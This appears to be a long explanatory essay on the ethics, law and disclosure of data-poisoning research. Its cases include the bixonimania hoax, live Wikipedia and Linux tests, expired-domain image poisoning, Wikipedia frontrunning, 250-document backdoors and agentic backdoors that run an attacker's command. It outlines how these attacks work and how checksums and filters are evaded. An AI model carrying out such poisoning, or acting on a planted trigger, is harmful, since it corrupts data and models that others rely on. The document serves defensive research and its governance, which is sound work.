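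*Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026) describes how chatbots began repeating the claim within weeks. Microsoft's Copilot repeated it in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Futurism reports that Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity did too.

The falsehood also reached the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, in a paper by three researchers at a medical institute in India who cited the preprints as genuine sources, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The journal later retracted the paper. Reuther suspects that some researchers let AI tools collect their references and never read them. That would explain how the jokes went unnoticed, though people copied citations from each other long before chatbots existed.

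The preprint server has since taken both papers down. Reuther asks whether they should have stayed online. Leaving them up would let crawlers and search tools keep finding them, but with the papers gone, a reader who comes across the name elsewhere can no longer open the source and see how absurd it is.

#### Training or live search?

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. The model can learn it from training data, or the chatbot can find the preprint through a web search when somebody asks a question and summarise it, without any change to the model's parameters. Only the first is data poisoning. Osmanovic Thunström told an interviewer, in a remark quoted by Smithsonian magazine, that she hadn't expected preprints to be "weighed into the database as seriously" as they were, but "database" could mean either the training data or the web search results.

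Search is the likelier explanation for the earliest answers. Perplexity is a search engine, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing. Developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a model available a few weeks after the preprints appeared had probably not been trained on them. Later answers are harder to explain. When the journal *Nature* asked about the disease in 2026, ChatGPT called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Futurism reports that ChatGPT described it as real a few days later. Models aren't normally retrained within days, so the difference could come from different search results, randomness in how models generate text, or an update to the product.

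A chatbot may also have no source at all. Asked about a disease with a plausible name, a language model may simply make up a description. A researcher could separate the three explanations with a few controls:

- Ask a model whose training data are older than the preprints, with web search switched off. If it describes the disease, it is inventing the answer.
- Ask the same model with search switched on. Any increase comes from search.
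- Ask a newer model with search off, and compare it with the older one. An increase suggests that the newer model learned the claim in training, although newer models may also be more or less inclined to invent things.
- Ask every model about a second invented disease that nobody has ever published. This measures how often each one invents an answer.

These controls work best before the hoax becomes famous. Many web articles now explain that bixonimania is fake, and a model trained on them will also learn the correction.

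Researchers could have studied most of the chatbots' behavior in private. To test the search route, they could have hidden the preprints from everyone except the chatbot, as Gyevnár and colleagues did with their false datasets. To test the training route, they could have added the invented disease to a private copy of a text collection. But a private test would not have produced the study's most informative result and clearest harm, the citation in *Cureus*, which required real authors, reviewers and editors who didn't know about the experiment.

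### When is a live test worth the cost?

The best argument for live tests is that only they reveal how real defenders respond. A private copy of Wikipedia has no editors. A simulated software project can have real reviewers, but they know they are in a study and may read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nothing depends on it. Researchers can't use public records to count the falsehoods nobody notices, because they would have to know which statements are false. Defenders also do things that a researcher might not think to simulate. The kernel developers stopped reading patches from "James Bond" once they realized the name was fake, and Wikipedia's editors used one bad edit to find the next.

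A small live test can even improve a large passive one. Suppose editors eventually catch a share d of all false edits, and F(t) is the share of those catches that come within a time t. Then the share of false edits still in place at time t is

S(t) = 1 − d × F(t)

The passive estimate for Wikipedia assumes that editors catch every false edit, so the share caught, d, is 1. Since 68% of reversions come within an hour, 32% of false edits would still be in place after that time. Using Magnus's adjusted result of d = 36% raises the figure to 1 − 0.36 × 0.68, or about 76%, with a range of roughly 63% to 86% given his small sample. The calculation is rough because it mixes data from different years and counts flagged claims as caught, but even the low end is about twice the passive figure. Magnus's test of 36 trivial claims provided an estimate of how many false edits editors miss, which 18 months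 of edit history couldn't provide.

Live tests are valuable because they show how defenders react, but those reactions also limit them. Once defenders notice something suspicious, they treat everything that follows differently, so a researcher who wants to measure how isolated falsehoods fare can insert only a few, which leaves a wide margin of error. A larger test would narrow the margin, but it would create more work for volunteers, mislead more readers, and increasingly measure the response to a mass attack. Live tests are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. After the Minnesota study, for example, kernel developers had good reason to look harder at patches from any unfamiliar academic.

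Judged by what each experiment added, Magnus's is the easiest to justify. He was studying edits that leave no trace when they succeed, and his claims were minor and mostly short-lived. The Linux study is the hardest to justify, because the researchers could have learned more from existing commits or a simulated project. Bixonimania falls between the two. The retracted paper is evidence of a real weakness in scientific publishing, but a false disease is riskier than a false anecdote about a philosopher, and the experiment lasted long enough for its author to lose control of it.

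The Minnesota researchers could have avoided some of the harm, even in a live test, by asking a few senior kernel developers for permission without telling the ordinary reviewers. Those developers could then have blocked a faulty patch before it was merged and vouched for the group's other work afterwards. The reviewers would still have spent time on fake patches without agreeing to it.

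## What do ethics rules and the law require?

The main ethics codes and computer crime laws were not written with data poisoning in mind, so researchers work under general guidance for computer security research, the rules of the conferences where they publish, the terms of the websites they use, and ordinary law. All of these place few restrictions on experiments on private copies and become stricter once a study affects other people.

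### The Menlo Report

Most ethics rules in computer security draw on *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research on people, to research on computers and networks. It also adds a fourth principle, about the law.

| Principle | What researchers should do | A question it raises about data poisoning |
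|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent from the people they study, and respect others whom the study affects | Has anyone who would receive altered data agreed to it? |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and assess risks and benefits systematically | Would a private copy answer the question at less risk? |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly, and don't choose subjects for convenience | Would volunteers do the cleaning up while AI companies get the benefit? |
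| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and answer for the results | Do the terms of the hosting site allow false data? |

Ethics boards in the US usually ask whether a study has "human subjects". A human subject is a living person whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains, or about whom the researcher obtains data by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings. Dittrich and colleagues argue that it is better to ask whether the research could harm people. A study that puts an altered photograph in a public dataset may have no human subjects under this definition, but the photograph could still harm someone who relies on a model trained on it.

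The principles are not binding, and the report recommends no way of enforcing them. EPIC (2012), a US privacy group, objected to this and urged the department to follow federal privacy law instead. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) that the department has since marked the report as archived without replacing it. It is still the usual reference. Hantke and colleagues found that the leading security conferences did not begin to cite it in their calls for papers until 2022, ten years after it appeared. People they interviewed found it hard to apply and too focused on the problems of its time.

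### The USENIX guidelines of 2026

USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, applied the principles by requiring every paper for its 2026 conference to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. By default, the appendix had to be a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone the study may affect and how, and explains why the study should go ahead or not. Authors could use another method if they justified it. The organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

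The analysis has to cover both tangible harms, such as lost money, and violations of people's rights that cause no visible damage, such as studying data they wanted to keep private. A team therefore can't defend an experiment only by pointing out that it caused no tangible harm.

Authors also have to give separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it. For example, poisoning a private copy may put nobody at risk, but publishing a detailed account of the method could help an attacker. Under the guidelines, the right choice is sometimes not to run a study, or not to publish a finished one.

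Researchers who want to experiment on a live system without consent must first work out how the experiment could harm the provider, including by taking up staff time and corrupting data, and how it could affect the provider's ordinary users. They should consider other methods, even harder ones, make the experiment as small as they can, and explain any remaining risk. A live poisoning test is difficult to justify by these standards because the attack works by corrupting somebody's data.

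Researchers who deceive participants should explain why the deception was necessary and normally tell the participants the truth afterwards. Someone who poisoned a public dataset could rarely tell the people they had deceived, because they wouldn't know who had downloaded it.

USENIX also does not accept ethics board approval or a similar published study as sufficient justification, though both are common defences. Ethics boards often know little about computer security or the norms of the field. The circumstances of the earlier study may have been different, and repeating an informative experiment may teach the field little.

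Repeated studies take up more of volunteers' time. Suppose a team puts 36 false claims into an encyclopedia and volunteers spend five minutes on each, or three hours in all. If 50 other teams cite that study and do the same, volunteers lose another 150 hours, and each repetition probably adds less knowledge than the one before.

Researchers also can't make up for a harm they expected by advising others to avoid it. If they discover an unexpected harm afterwards, they should report it and describe what they have done to repair it, though the conference may still reject the paper.

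### Other conferences, and the rules for 2027

USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 conference, though it strongly encourages authors to write one. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject one on ethical grounds. The organisers expect studies that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Training a model on a private poisoned dataset would probably count as an established method, but a live test would not.

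USENIX gives no reason for the change, but the compulsory version caused problems early on. Hantke and colleagues report that the requirement, introduced for 2025, surprised many authors. The conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they had no ethics section. Several people the researchers interviewed warned that too many rules would lead authors to write the section just to comply, for instance by having a language model produce it.

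The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still requires authors to fill in an ethics field when they register a paper, although they may enter "None". Authors who experiment on live systems that belong to others must discuss possible harms, including wasting employees' time and upsetting or confusing the people who run or use the system. This requirement would cover most of what the Linux developers complained about after the University of Minnesota's fake patches. A research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag and can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide.

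The template for ACM CCS 2026, another of the four, requires an ethics section only if a paper raises ethical concerns. It describes board approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" and refers authors to the 2026 USENIX guidelines for details. The AsiaCCS 2027 *Call for Papers* also limits the requirement to papers that may raise concerns.

Much research on poisoning appears at machine learning conferences, whose rules deal more with a paper's wider effects. In 2025, NeurIPS had a code of ethics and a checklist for authors, ICML required a statement about a paper's possible impact on society, and ICLR had a code of ethics but made the ethics statement optional. None of the three required authors to go through the affected parties one by one.

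### The purchase of expired domains, party by party

In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct stakeholders, who take part in a study or have their systems or data examined, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected later. They recommend listing both when a project begins and again when its methods are settled.

Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and counted requests for images. Their study is a good example because it affected many people, but only slightly.

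| Party | How the study could affect them | What the researchers did about it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People downloading a dataset | The server logs their requests | Hashed their IP addresses, published only totals, promised to delete the logs | They had not agreed, and most would never see the notice |
| Other visitors to the domains | The server logs their requests too | Put a notice on each home page | They had not agreed either, but could read the notice |
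| Former owners of the domains | Somebody else holds a name they may have lost by mistake | Offered to return it | An owner who didn't look would not learn of the offer |
| Makers of the datasets | Bad publicity and extra work | Left the datasets unchanged | The weakness becomes public |
| Registrars and companies that answer domain lookups | Extra traffic | Limited the lookups and price checks | Very little |
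| Users of models trained on the data | No effect, because the server sent no images | Nothing further was needed | Publication could help attackers, or lead to better defences |
| The researchers | Complaints or legal claims | Had the plan reviewed beforehand | A small legal risk |

Considering each party in turn also raises questions that a general weighing of risks could miss. Whoever buys a domain can set up a mail server and receive messages meant for the former owner, which might include invoices or password resets. Counting image requests doesn't require a mail server, so a team could remove this risk by not running one, and could say so in its analysis.

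The missing consent is harder to deal with. Dittrich and colleagues set out four conditions under which US rules let an ethics board waive it. The board in this case was Swiss, but the conditions are still a useful test:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk. This seems true, since a downloader received the same result as from a dead link.
- The waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. This depends on how well the researchers protected the logs.
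- The research would be impracticable without the waiver. This holds, because the team didn't know who the downloaders were.
- The researchers inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. This is the weakest point, since few downloaders would have seen the notice.

The team could have asked the datasets' makers to post a notice where people get the list of addresses. Posting it during the study might have led people to skip those domains, which would have spoiled the count, but posting it afterwards would have had few drawbacks.

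Dittrich and colleagues also suggest that a network's owner can sometimes consent on behalf of its customers. That would hardly work here, because a dataset's makers have no comparable relationship with the strangers who download it. The makers' agreement would have been welcome, but it could not have replaced the downloaders' consent.

### Where consequences and consent point in different directions

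People can agree on every entry in such a table and still disagree about whether to run the study. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) traces many of these disagreements to two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists choose the action whose results have the best balance of benefit over harm. Deontologists start from duties and rights, and think some actions wrong a person even if the overall result is good.

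Kohno and colleagues invented a case in which two kinds of ethical reasoning conflict. A medical implant has a security flaw, its manufacturer no longer exists, nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. If researchers reveal the flaw, some frightened patients will have the device removed and lose years of life. If they keep quiet, patients can't make an informed choice. Weighing consequences favours silence, while respect for the patients' right to decide favours telling them.

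The domain study can be varied in a similar way:

| Version of the study | Weighing consequences | Respecting consent |
|---|---|---|
| Poison a private copy | In favour | In favour |
| Buy domains, log requests and send no images | In favour, since the harm is very small | Doubtful, since nobody agreed to be studied |
| Send a harmless marker image | Possibly in favour | Against |
| Send images meant to corrupt models | Against | Against |

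In the third version, researchers might answer each request with a picture of an invented logo and later test whether public models recognise it. This would show that outside images reach finished models, which the request log couldn't show. A consequentialist might approve if the logo did no damage, but a deontologist would object that the researchers had altered strangers' datasets and models for their own purposes, and that even a small alteration needs permission.

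Real cases are less clear than invented ones because nobody knows the results in advance. Kohno and colleagues could stipulate in their invented cases that no attacker would ever appear, but researchers can't be sure that a real marker will stay harmless in every later dataset that copies it, and they can't take it back. A cautious consequentialist might therefore reject the marker too.

Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge an action by its actual or its likely results. One of the Minnesota patches turned out to be harmless, but the researchers wrongly believed it was faulty when they sent it. It was as questionable as the others if judged by what they expected to happen.

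Kohno and colleagues don't recommend one tradition over the other. They hope to help reviewers who disagree about a paper without noticing that they are applying different standards. They also warn researchers against picking whichever framework supports a decision they have already made. Similarly, under the USENIX guidelines, authors should explain which path they chose and why if different principles lead to different conclusions.

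### How often do papers discuss ethics?

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers published at the four leading security conferences in 2024, when none of the four yet required an ethics discussion.

| What the paper discussed | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics in any form | 315 | 27% |
| Reporting security flaws to those responsible | 257 | 22% |
| Balancing or reducing risks | 159 | 14% |
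| Confidentiality | 110 | 10% |
| Informed consent | 89 | 8% |
| Compliance with the law | 56 | 5% |
| The Menlo Report by name | 36 | 3% |

The 839 papers without any discussion of ethics did not necessarily involve misconduct. Most of them presented proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, and didn't study people or report specific vulnerabilities. Researchers can also discuss ethics at length before an experiment and not mention it in the paper.

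Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (about 21%) of the other 1,038. Most data poisoning experiments have no human subjects in the usual sense, so papers about them fall into the group that discusses ethics less often, even when the methods could affect thousands of people.

The researchers also interviewed 24 people who work in computer security, many of whom had reviewed papers or chaired committees. Most had no formal training in ethics and had learned from supervisors, colleagues and experience. They commonly described ethics as balancing harms and benefits, but found this hard to do. Two of them would probably disagree about the domain study. One said that avoiding a little harm could itself be unethical if the research would do a lot of good, while the other would never study people without their knowledge.

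Some interviewees had dropped projects because they couldn't find an acceptable method. Published papers don't record these decisions, so a count of ethics sections probably understates how much researchers think about ethics. The interviews may overstate it, because people who agree to talk about research ethics are likely to care about it more than most.

Reviewers rely mostly on what authors tell them. One interviewee thought that a reviewer can't determine whether a study was ethical, only whether its authors addressed the issues in writing. Conference review also happens after the experiment, so rejecting a paper can't remove any poison the experiment left in a dataset.

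### Wikipedia's rules and other terms of service

The owners of a website can act sooner than a conference can. Under the "not a laboratory" section of Wikipedia's policy on what the site is not, researchers may study most of its public data without asking but may not disrupt the community or damage articles, even temporarily. Those who do can lose their editing rights. Anyone planning a controversial project should first discuss it with other editors. Other rules forbid hoaxes and disruptive edits made to prove a point, and the site's terms of use prohibit posting false content with the intent to deceive.

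Under these rules, researchers may analyse Wikipedia's edit history but may not insert false claims to see how long they last. A researcher who planned to remove the claims after 48 hours, as Magnus did, would still break the rules, because they ban even temporary damage. The rules do not rule out a test that the community has agreed to.

The terms of sites for sharing data and code may forbid false identities or misleading material. Gyevnár and colleagues' pseudonymous uploads may have broken such terms even though the datasets were private. USENIX doesn't forbid experiments that break a site's terms, but it asks authors to have assessed the risk and concluded that the breach was justified. It lets them leave the details out of the paper. Dittrich and colleagues are stricter, saying that researchers should check and respect contracts, and that anyone who departs from the rules in the public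 interest should accept the consequences.

### Computer misuse law

In the US, the main computer crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that someone allowed to use certain files doesn't go beyond their access merely by using them for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, write that many researchers now believe they face only civil lawsuits.

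The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research may not protect live poisoning tests. It applies to research designed to avoid harm to the public, and a team that poisoned a dataset in use would struggle to meet that condition. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

A person who serves altered images from their own domain doesn't enter anyone else's computer, so the Act's ban on unauthorised access may not be the relevant provision. But the Act also forbids knowingly sending information to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. A prosecutor could argue that a false image impairs the dataset that receives it. The defence could answer that the computer stored exactly the file it had requested, and that the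 image, though misleading, was undamaged. No court appears to have decided the question.

The answer may also depend on the country. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to make data less reliable, which seems closer to data poisoning. A court would still have to decide whether the poisoning was unauthorised.

### Fraud law

Xiao and colleagues began to consider fraud law while planning a test of online age checks. They had designed the test to avoid unauthorised access to any system, but it still required them to give false information, and they concluded that fraud law was the larger obstacle.

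They define deception in research as a false or misleading statement about the researchers' identity, motives or methods, made to a person or computer system to gain information or access, or to measure the response. One of their examples is entering false information into an AI system to influence its output. A live poisoning test would often fit this definition, especially if the researchers used invented names.

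Deception isn't automatically fraud. The US wire fraud statute applies to schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically, and researchers usually want only knowledge. Jakobsson and Myers similarly argued in 2006 that researchers studying phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into giving away passwords, aren't breaking the law if they don't intend to benefit from the deception. Xiao and colleagues think the legal problem is more serious than that. A researcher who used a false identity to obtain something of value, such as free computing time, would probably be in a weaker legal position than one who posted a false sentence under a pseudonym.

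Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier paper on fraud experiments, which warned that a study identical to reality "constitutes a real-world fraud attempt". Likewise, a live poisoning test that copies an attacker in every detail is a real attack. Xiao and colleagues also point out that governments may have both the means and the motive to use criminal law against research that embarrasses them, such as research on political disinformation.

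The legal position varies with the method:

| Method | Fairly clear | Untested or dependent on details |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a private copy | It changes nobody else's data | Copyright and the dataset's licence |
| Buying expired domains and logging requests | Anyone may register a lapsed name | Trademarks in the name, and data protection law, which can treat even a hashed IP address as personal data |
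| Serving altered images from such a domain | The buyer controls the server | Whether this counts as damage to a computer, and whether a company that trained on the images could claim compensation |
| Adding false claims to Wikipedia | It breaks the site's rules | Whether it is also a crime |
| Uploading a false dataset under a pseudonym | The site can remove it and close the account | Whether it is fraud, and whether keeping the dataset private makes a difference |
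| Planting harmless data with a developer's agreement | The developer has authorised it | What the developer owes to people who later use the model |

### Proposals to protect good-faith research

US law protects some security research. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted material, but it has exemptions for security testing and encryption research. Xiao and colleagues describe no comparable exemption from fraud law.

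A 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues calls for legal protection and guaranteed technical access for researchers who examine AI systems. Under a related proposal, known as a safe harbour, AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Access matters for poisoning research too, because a company can disable the models in an experiment, as OpenAI did to Bowen and colleagues.

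Such a promise would help researchers who poison a model through a company's own service, because the company that makes the promise is also the one affected. It would help much less with tests on public data, because a company can give up only its own right to sue. It can't give up that right for the volunteers who maintain an encyclopedia or for other developers who download the same dataset, and it can't prevent a criminal prosecution.

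## Who should be warned, and what should be published?

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product normally tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. This is harder with training data, because one weakness can affect many datasets and may have no owner who could fix it.

Carlini and colleagues were able to follow the usual practice. They warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets about the expired domains and suggested a remedy. They also described their analysis of Wikipedia to researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site. Those researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

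### Checksums for image datasets

The remedy for the image datasets was a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. The dataset's makers calculate the code h = H(x) for each original image x and publish it beside the image's address. The user's downloading program then does the same for the file it receives, x′, and keeps the file only if

H(x′) = h

With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel produces a different code, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code. Someone who bought an expired domain could still send a different picture, but the program would throw it away.

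By the version of the paper that appeared in 2024, the ten datasets and three newer ones stood as follows:

| Datasets | Protection of the images |
|---|---|
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | Checksums, added after the warning |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Checksums from before the study, which most download scripts ignored |
| COYO-700M | A looser code that tolerates small changes |
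| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC (all 2023) | None, although they came out after the first version of the paper |

The warning therefore worked on most of the people who received it, but it didn't change how other teams published new datasets.

The count of six probably overstates the protection today. Four of the six are LAION datasets, which LAION took offline in December 2023. Nobody had kept the original image files of LAION-400M, so its checksums must come from a later download. They can show only whether an image has changed since that download, so they would not detect one that an attacker had already replaced.

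Checksums also do nothing unless the downloading program verifies them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, and found that only one script per dataset could do this. They therefore added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind most of the requests they had logged, but it protects only the people who use it.

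Users have a reason to leave the check off. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The check would have discarded the other 62%, though nearly all of them were probably harmless copies.

The looser code used for COYO-700M, a perceptual hash, avoids most of this loss because pictures that look alike get similar codes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its code matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a defence without major drawbacks would need a new idea.

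Checksums also require users to trust the maintainers, who could hand out a false list or lose control of it to an intruder. The researchers suggest keeping a public log of every published list, similar to the logs that record websites' security certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list.

### Slower snapshots for Wikipedia

Frontrunning works because a bad edit only has to last until Wikipedia copies the page. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to increase how long it has to last.

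Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who can't tell when an article's turn will come has to keep the edit in place the whole time. If editors take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the copying takes a time T, the share of articles protected from an edit at a random moment is about

1 − Δ/T

The researchers estimate that a malicious edit to English Wikipedia lasts 2.5 hours before it is reverted. If copying were spread over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be copied without the malicious edit. An attacker who used several accounts to restore the edit after each reversion would poison more articles.

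Wikipedia could also copy the articles as usual, hold the copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. If anyone's corrections were accepted, an attacker could use the same day to delete good material. According to the researchers, extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo from 50% to 90%, so one-fifth as many would survive.

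That figure, like the 6.5% estimate, leaves out bad edits that nobody noticed. If editors caught only 36%, as in Magnus's experiment, and the timing stayed the same, the surviving share would be

- after five minutes: 1 − 0.36 × 0.5 = 82%
- after a day: 1 − 0.36 × 0.9 = about 68%

The delay would then remove only about a sixth of the false claims that would otherwise reach the snapshot. It works well against crude vandalism but poorly against plausible falsehoods, which are more useful for planting a false belief in a model.

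Carlini and colleagues report that they sent Wikimedia both proposals, but they don't record any change to the snapshots.

### When the weakness has no owner

Neither remedy works for the web as a whole. Common Crawl copies pages that other people write, and there is no trusted original to compare them with. Nobody reviews changes, and an honest owner may rewrite a page completely between two crawls. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers trust a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This would also remove honest material that appears only once, such as most family photographs. The researchers left the details to later work because the right choices depend on how each developer uses the data.

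USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, since somebody else may find it independently and fixing it takes time. Researchers who want to wait must show that the delay is better for the people at risk. If a weakness is widespread, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinating organisation such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In their papers, researchers must name the parties they informed and describe the outcome.

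Researchers studying poisoning through the open web could take each part of the problem to the people able to address it. The developers of WordPress, which runs most pages with comment sections, could turn off anonymous comments by default. Developers of language models could filter out comments, and Common Crawl could mark which parts of a page came from visitors. None of these steps would completely prevent this kind of poisoning.

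Secrecy is harder to justify when a flaw has no complete repair. A private warning gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. The makers of an image dataset can publish checksums within a few months, so delaying publication that long makes sense. But nobody can say when language models will be safe from 250 poisoned documents. Researchers who waited for that might never publish, and developers who hadn't received a private warning would remain unprepared.

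Souly and colleagues were in this position, although Anthropic, a large AI developer, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, knew the result early because they carried out the study with the Alan Turing Institute. Other developers could learn what to do from public advice. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat training data as manufacturers treat their supplies, by checking the sources more carefully, filtering more strictly and testing the finished model for planted behaviour.

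### What three teams released

The materials released with a paper on poisoning carry different levels of risk. Code for training and testing a model helps other researchers repeat the experiment but is of little use to an outside attacker, who leaves the training to the victim. The poisoned documents, or a program that writes them, are much closer to what an attacker needs. A finished model with a known backdoor mostly helps people developing ways to detect backdoors, provided the planted behaviour is harmless, as in the public Gaperon models.

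Souly and colleagues did not release their code or data, because either might help attackers. But they described how they built their poisoned documents, so withholding the code and data does little to hinder a skilled attacker. It is a bigger obstacle for an honest team trying to repeat the work, because that team must rebuild the training set-up as well as the poison.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* took the opposite course and linked to its code on the first page. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both studies, so this was not a dispute between rival groups. The later study planted the more dangerous behaviour, an agent that runs an attacker's command. Open code lets others check an alarming result and test defences against it. It also saves an imitator some work, and more if it includes the means to produce the poison.

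Gyevnár and colleagues let anyone download their experiment code, their prompts and the audit that stopped their attack. They keep the falsified datasets, the code used to falsify them and the detailed results behind a password, which the first author gives out on request. In the paper, they only summarise the false stories that the datasets support, to avoid promoting them.

A password keeps out crawlers and AI research agents as well as dishonest people. If a falsified dataset is publicly available for replication, a crawl can pick it up, or an AI research agent can find it and take it for real, even if every human visitor understands that the data is false. The same applies to reports in which the agents present the false findings as fact. The researchers list the agents' reports among their public material but keep the detailed results locked, so it is unclear which reports a crawler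 could reach.

Access on request depends on one researcher, who has to decide whom to trust, perhaps for many years, and may change jobs or stop answering emails. A data archive with a fixed procedure would be more dependable.

### When a conference requires sharing

Security conferences increasingly want authors to share their material, called artifacts, so that others can check the results. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their artifacts publicly and permanently. A paper that doesn't comply faces immediate rejection, even if the conference has already conditionally accepted it.

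Following that rule literally for a poisoned dataset would conflict with research ethics, because a careful experiment is supposed to avoid leaving a permanent public copy of the poison.

The full USENIX call for papers for 2026 is more flexible. When they submit a paper, authors must provide everything needed to evaluate it or explain in an appendix why they can't. Acceptable reasons include licensing restrictions, harm connected with the people studied, and the risk that attackers will use a method before defences are in place.

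The three poisoning papers are not known to have gone through this process, but the rule is useful for comparing them. Gyevnár and colleagues' password would fit it well, since reviewers could get access and they explain the restriction. Souly and colleagues also give a reason, though "before defences are in place" implies that the secrecy will end at some point. That point may never come for poisoning, so a temporary exception could become permanent. Authors could address this by setting a date to reconsider, or by releasing the training code immediately and withholding only the poison.

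### Does publicity help the defender more?

Souly and colleagues admit that their paper could encourage attacks. They consider the added risk small because earlier papers had already described the attacks and their own didn't show that a backdoor survives realistic later training. They also argue that defenders need to know about attacks they had thought impossible. The UK AI Security Institute likewise writes that it released the research to raise awareness and prompt others to protect their models.

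Their main argument is that news of an attack should help the defender more than the attacker, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The defender can examine the dataset and the trained model afterwards, using everything learned in the meantime.

Publishing a detection method helps defenders against poison that is already in place. Suppose somebody posted poisoned documents in 2024 and a researcher publishes a way to find them in 2026. The old documents won't change in response, so a developer can search for them before the next training run. But an attacker who hasn't posted anything yet can read the same paper and write documents that the method misses.

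Defenders and attackers can also both change how many poisoned documents reach the model. If an attacker planted 250 documents and a filter removed 60% of them, only 100 would remain, too few even to make a model produce gibberish. An attacker who expected a filter to remove 90% could plant 2,500 instead. Publicity would then have made the attack ten times as large, and perhaps easier to notice, without preventing it.

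The defender's second move also does little good without something to search for. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that poison written as ordinary prose, with a trigger made of ordinary text, gives a filter little to detect. Inspecting the model is hard for the same reason. If a company has already let people download a model, it can't remove the backdoor from their copies.

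The argument is strongest for agents. Whatever the trigger is, a command has to run before it can do damage, so the defender has another chance to stop it. The same researchers recommend running agents in closed environments with as few permissions as possible, screening their commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A company that has read about the attack can do all this without finding any poisoned documents. A chatbot that gives a false medical answer has no equivalent last check, because the answer itself does the harm.

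Publicity probably favours defenders when they can act on a general warning, but much less when they have to find particular poisoned data. This depends on defenders reading the research and acting on it. Most of the image datasets' maintainers did so after a personal message, but the makers of three later datasets published them without checksums even though the paper was public.

### Poison Fountain

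Activists also read the research. Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI crawlers, began in January 2026, three months after Souly and colleagues published. Landymore quotes a statement on the campaign's website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species. A member told the news site *The Register* that regulation could no longer stop the technology and that only weapons were left.

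Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, describes the idea behind the Poison Fountain campaign as "largely based" on Anthropic's research from the previous October, the study by Souly and colleagues. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* also reports that research on the practicality of poisoning inspired the campaign. Both reports draw on *The Register*, whose source was a member of the group, so they don't independently confirm the link. Red Hot Cyber also says the campaigners thought the study confirmed how easy models are to subvert, which is a weaker claim than that it gave them the idea. Tarpits for crawlers were already running in early 2025, so a similar campaign might have appeared without the study.

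Withholding the code made no difference because the campaigners needed only the main result, that a few hundred documents can affect a model of any size tested. Nobody could have published the study without revealing that.

They also seem to have drawn too much from it. The 250 documents planted a backdoor, but Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, and the experiments by Halder and colleagues suggest that this kind of damage depends on the poison's *share* of the data. For its poison to make up even 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the campaign would have to get 15 billion tokens past the filters, or about 9 million documents of the length used in the gibberish experiment.

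The known supply of the campaign's documents is far smaller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 14 in Common Crawl's archive and didn't measure the documents' effect on a model.

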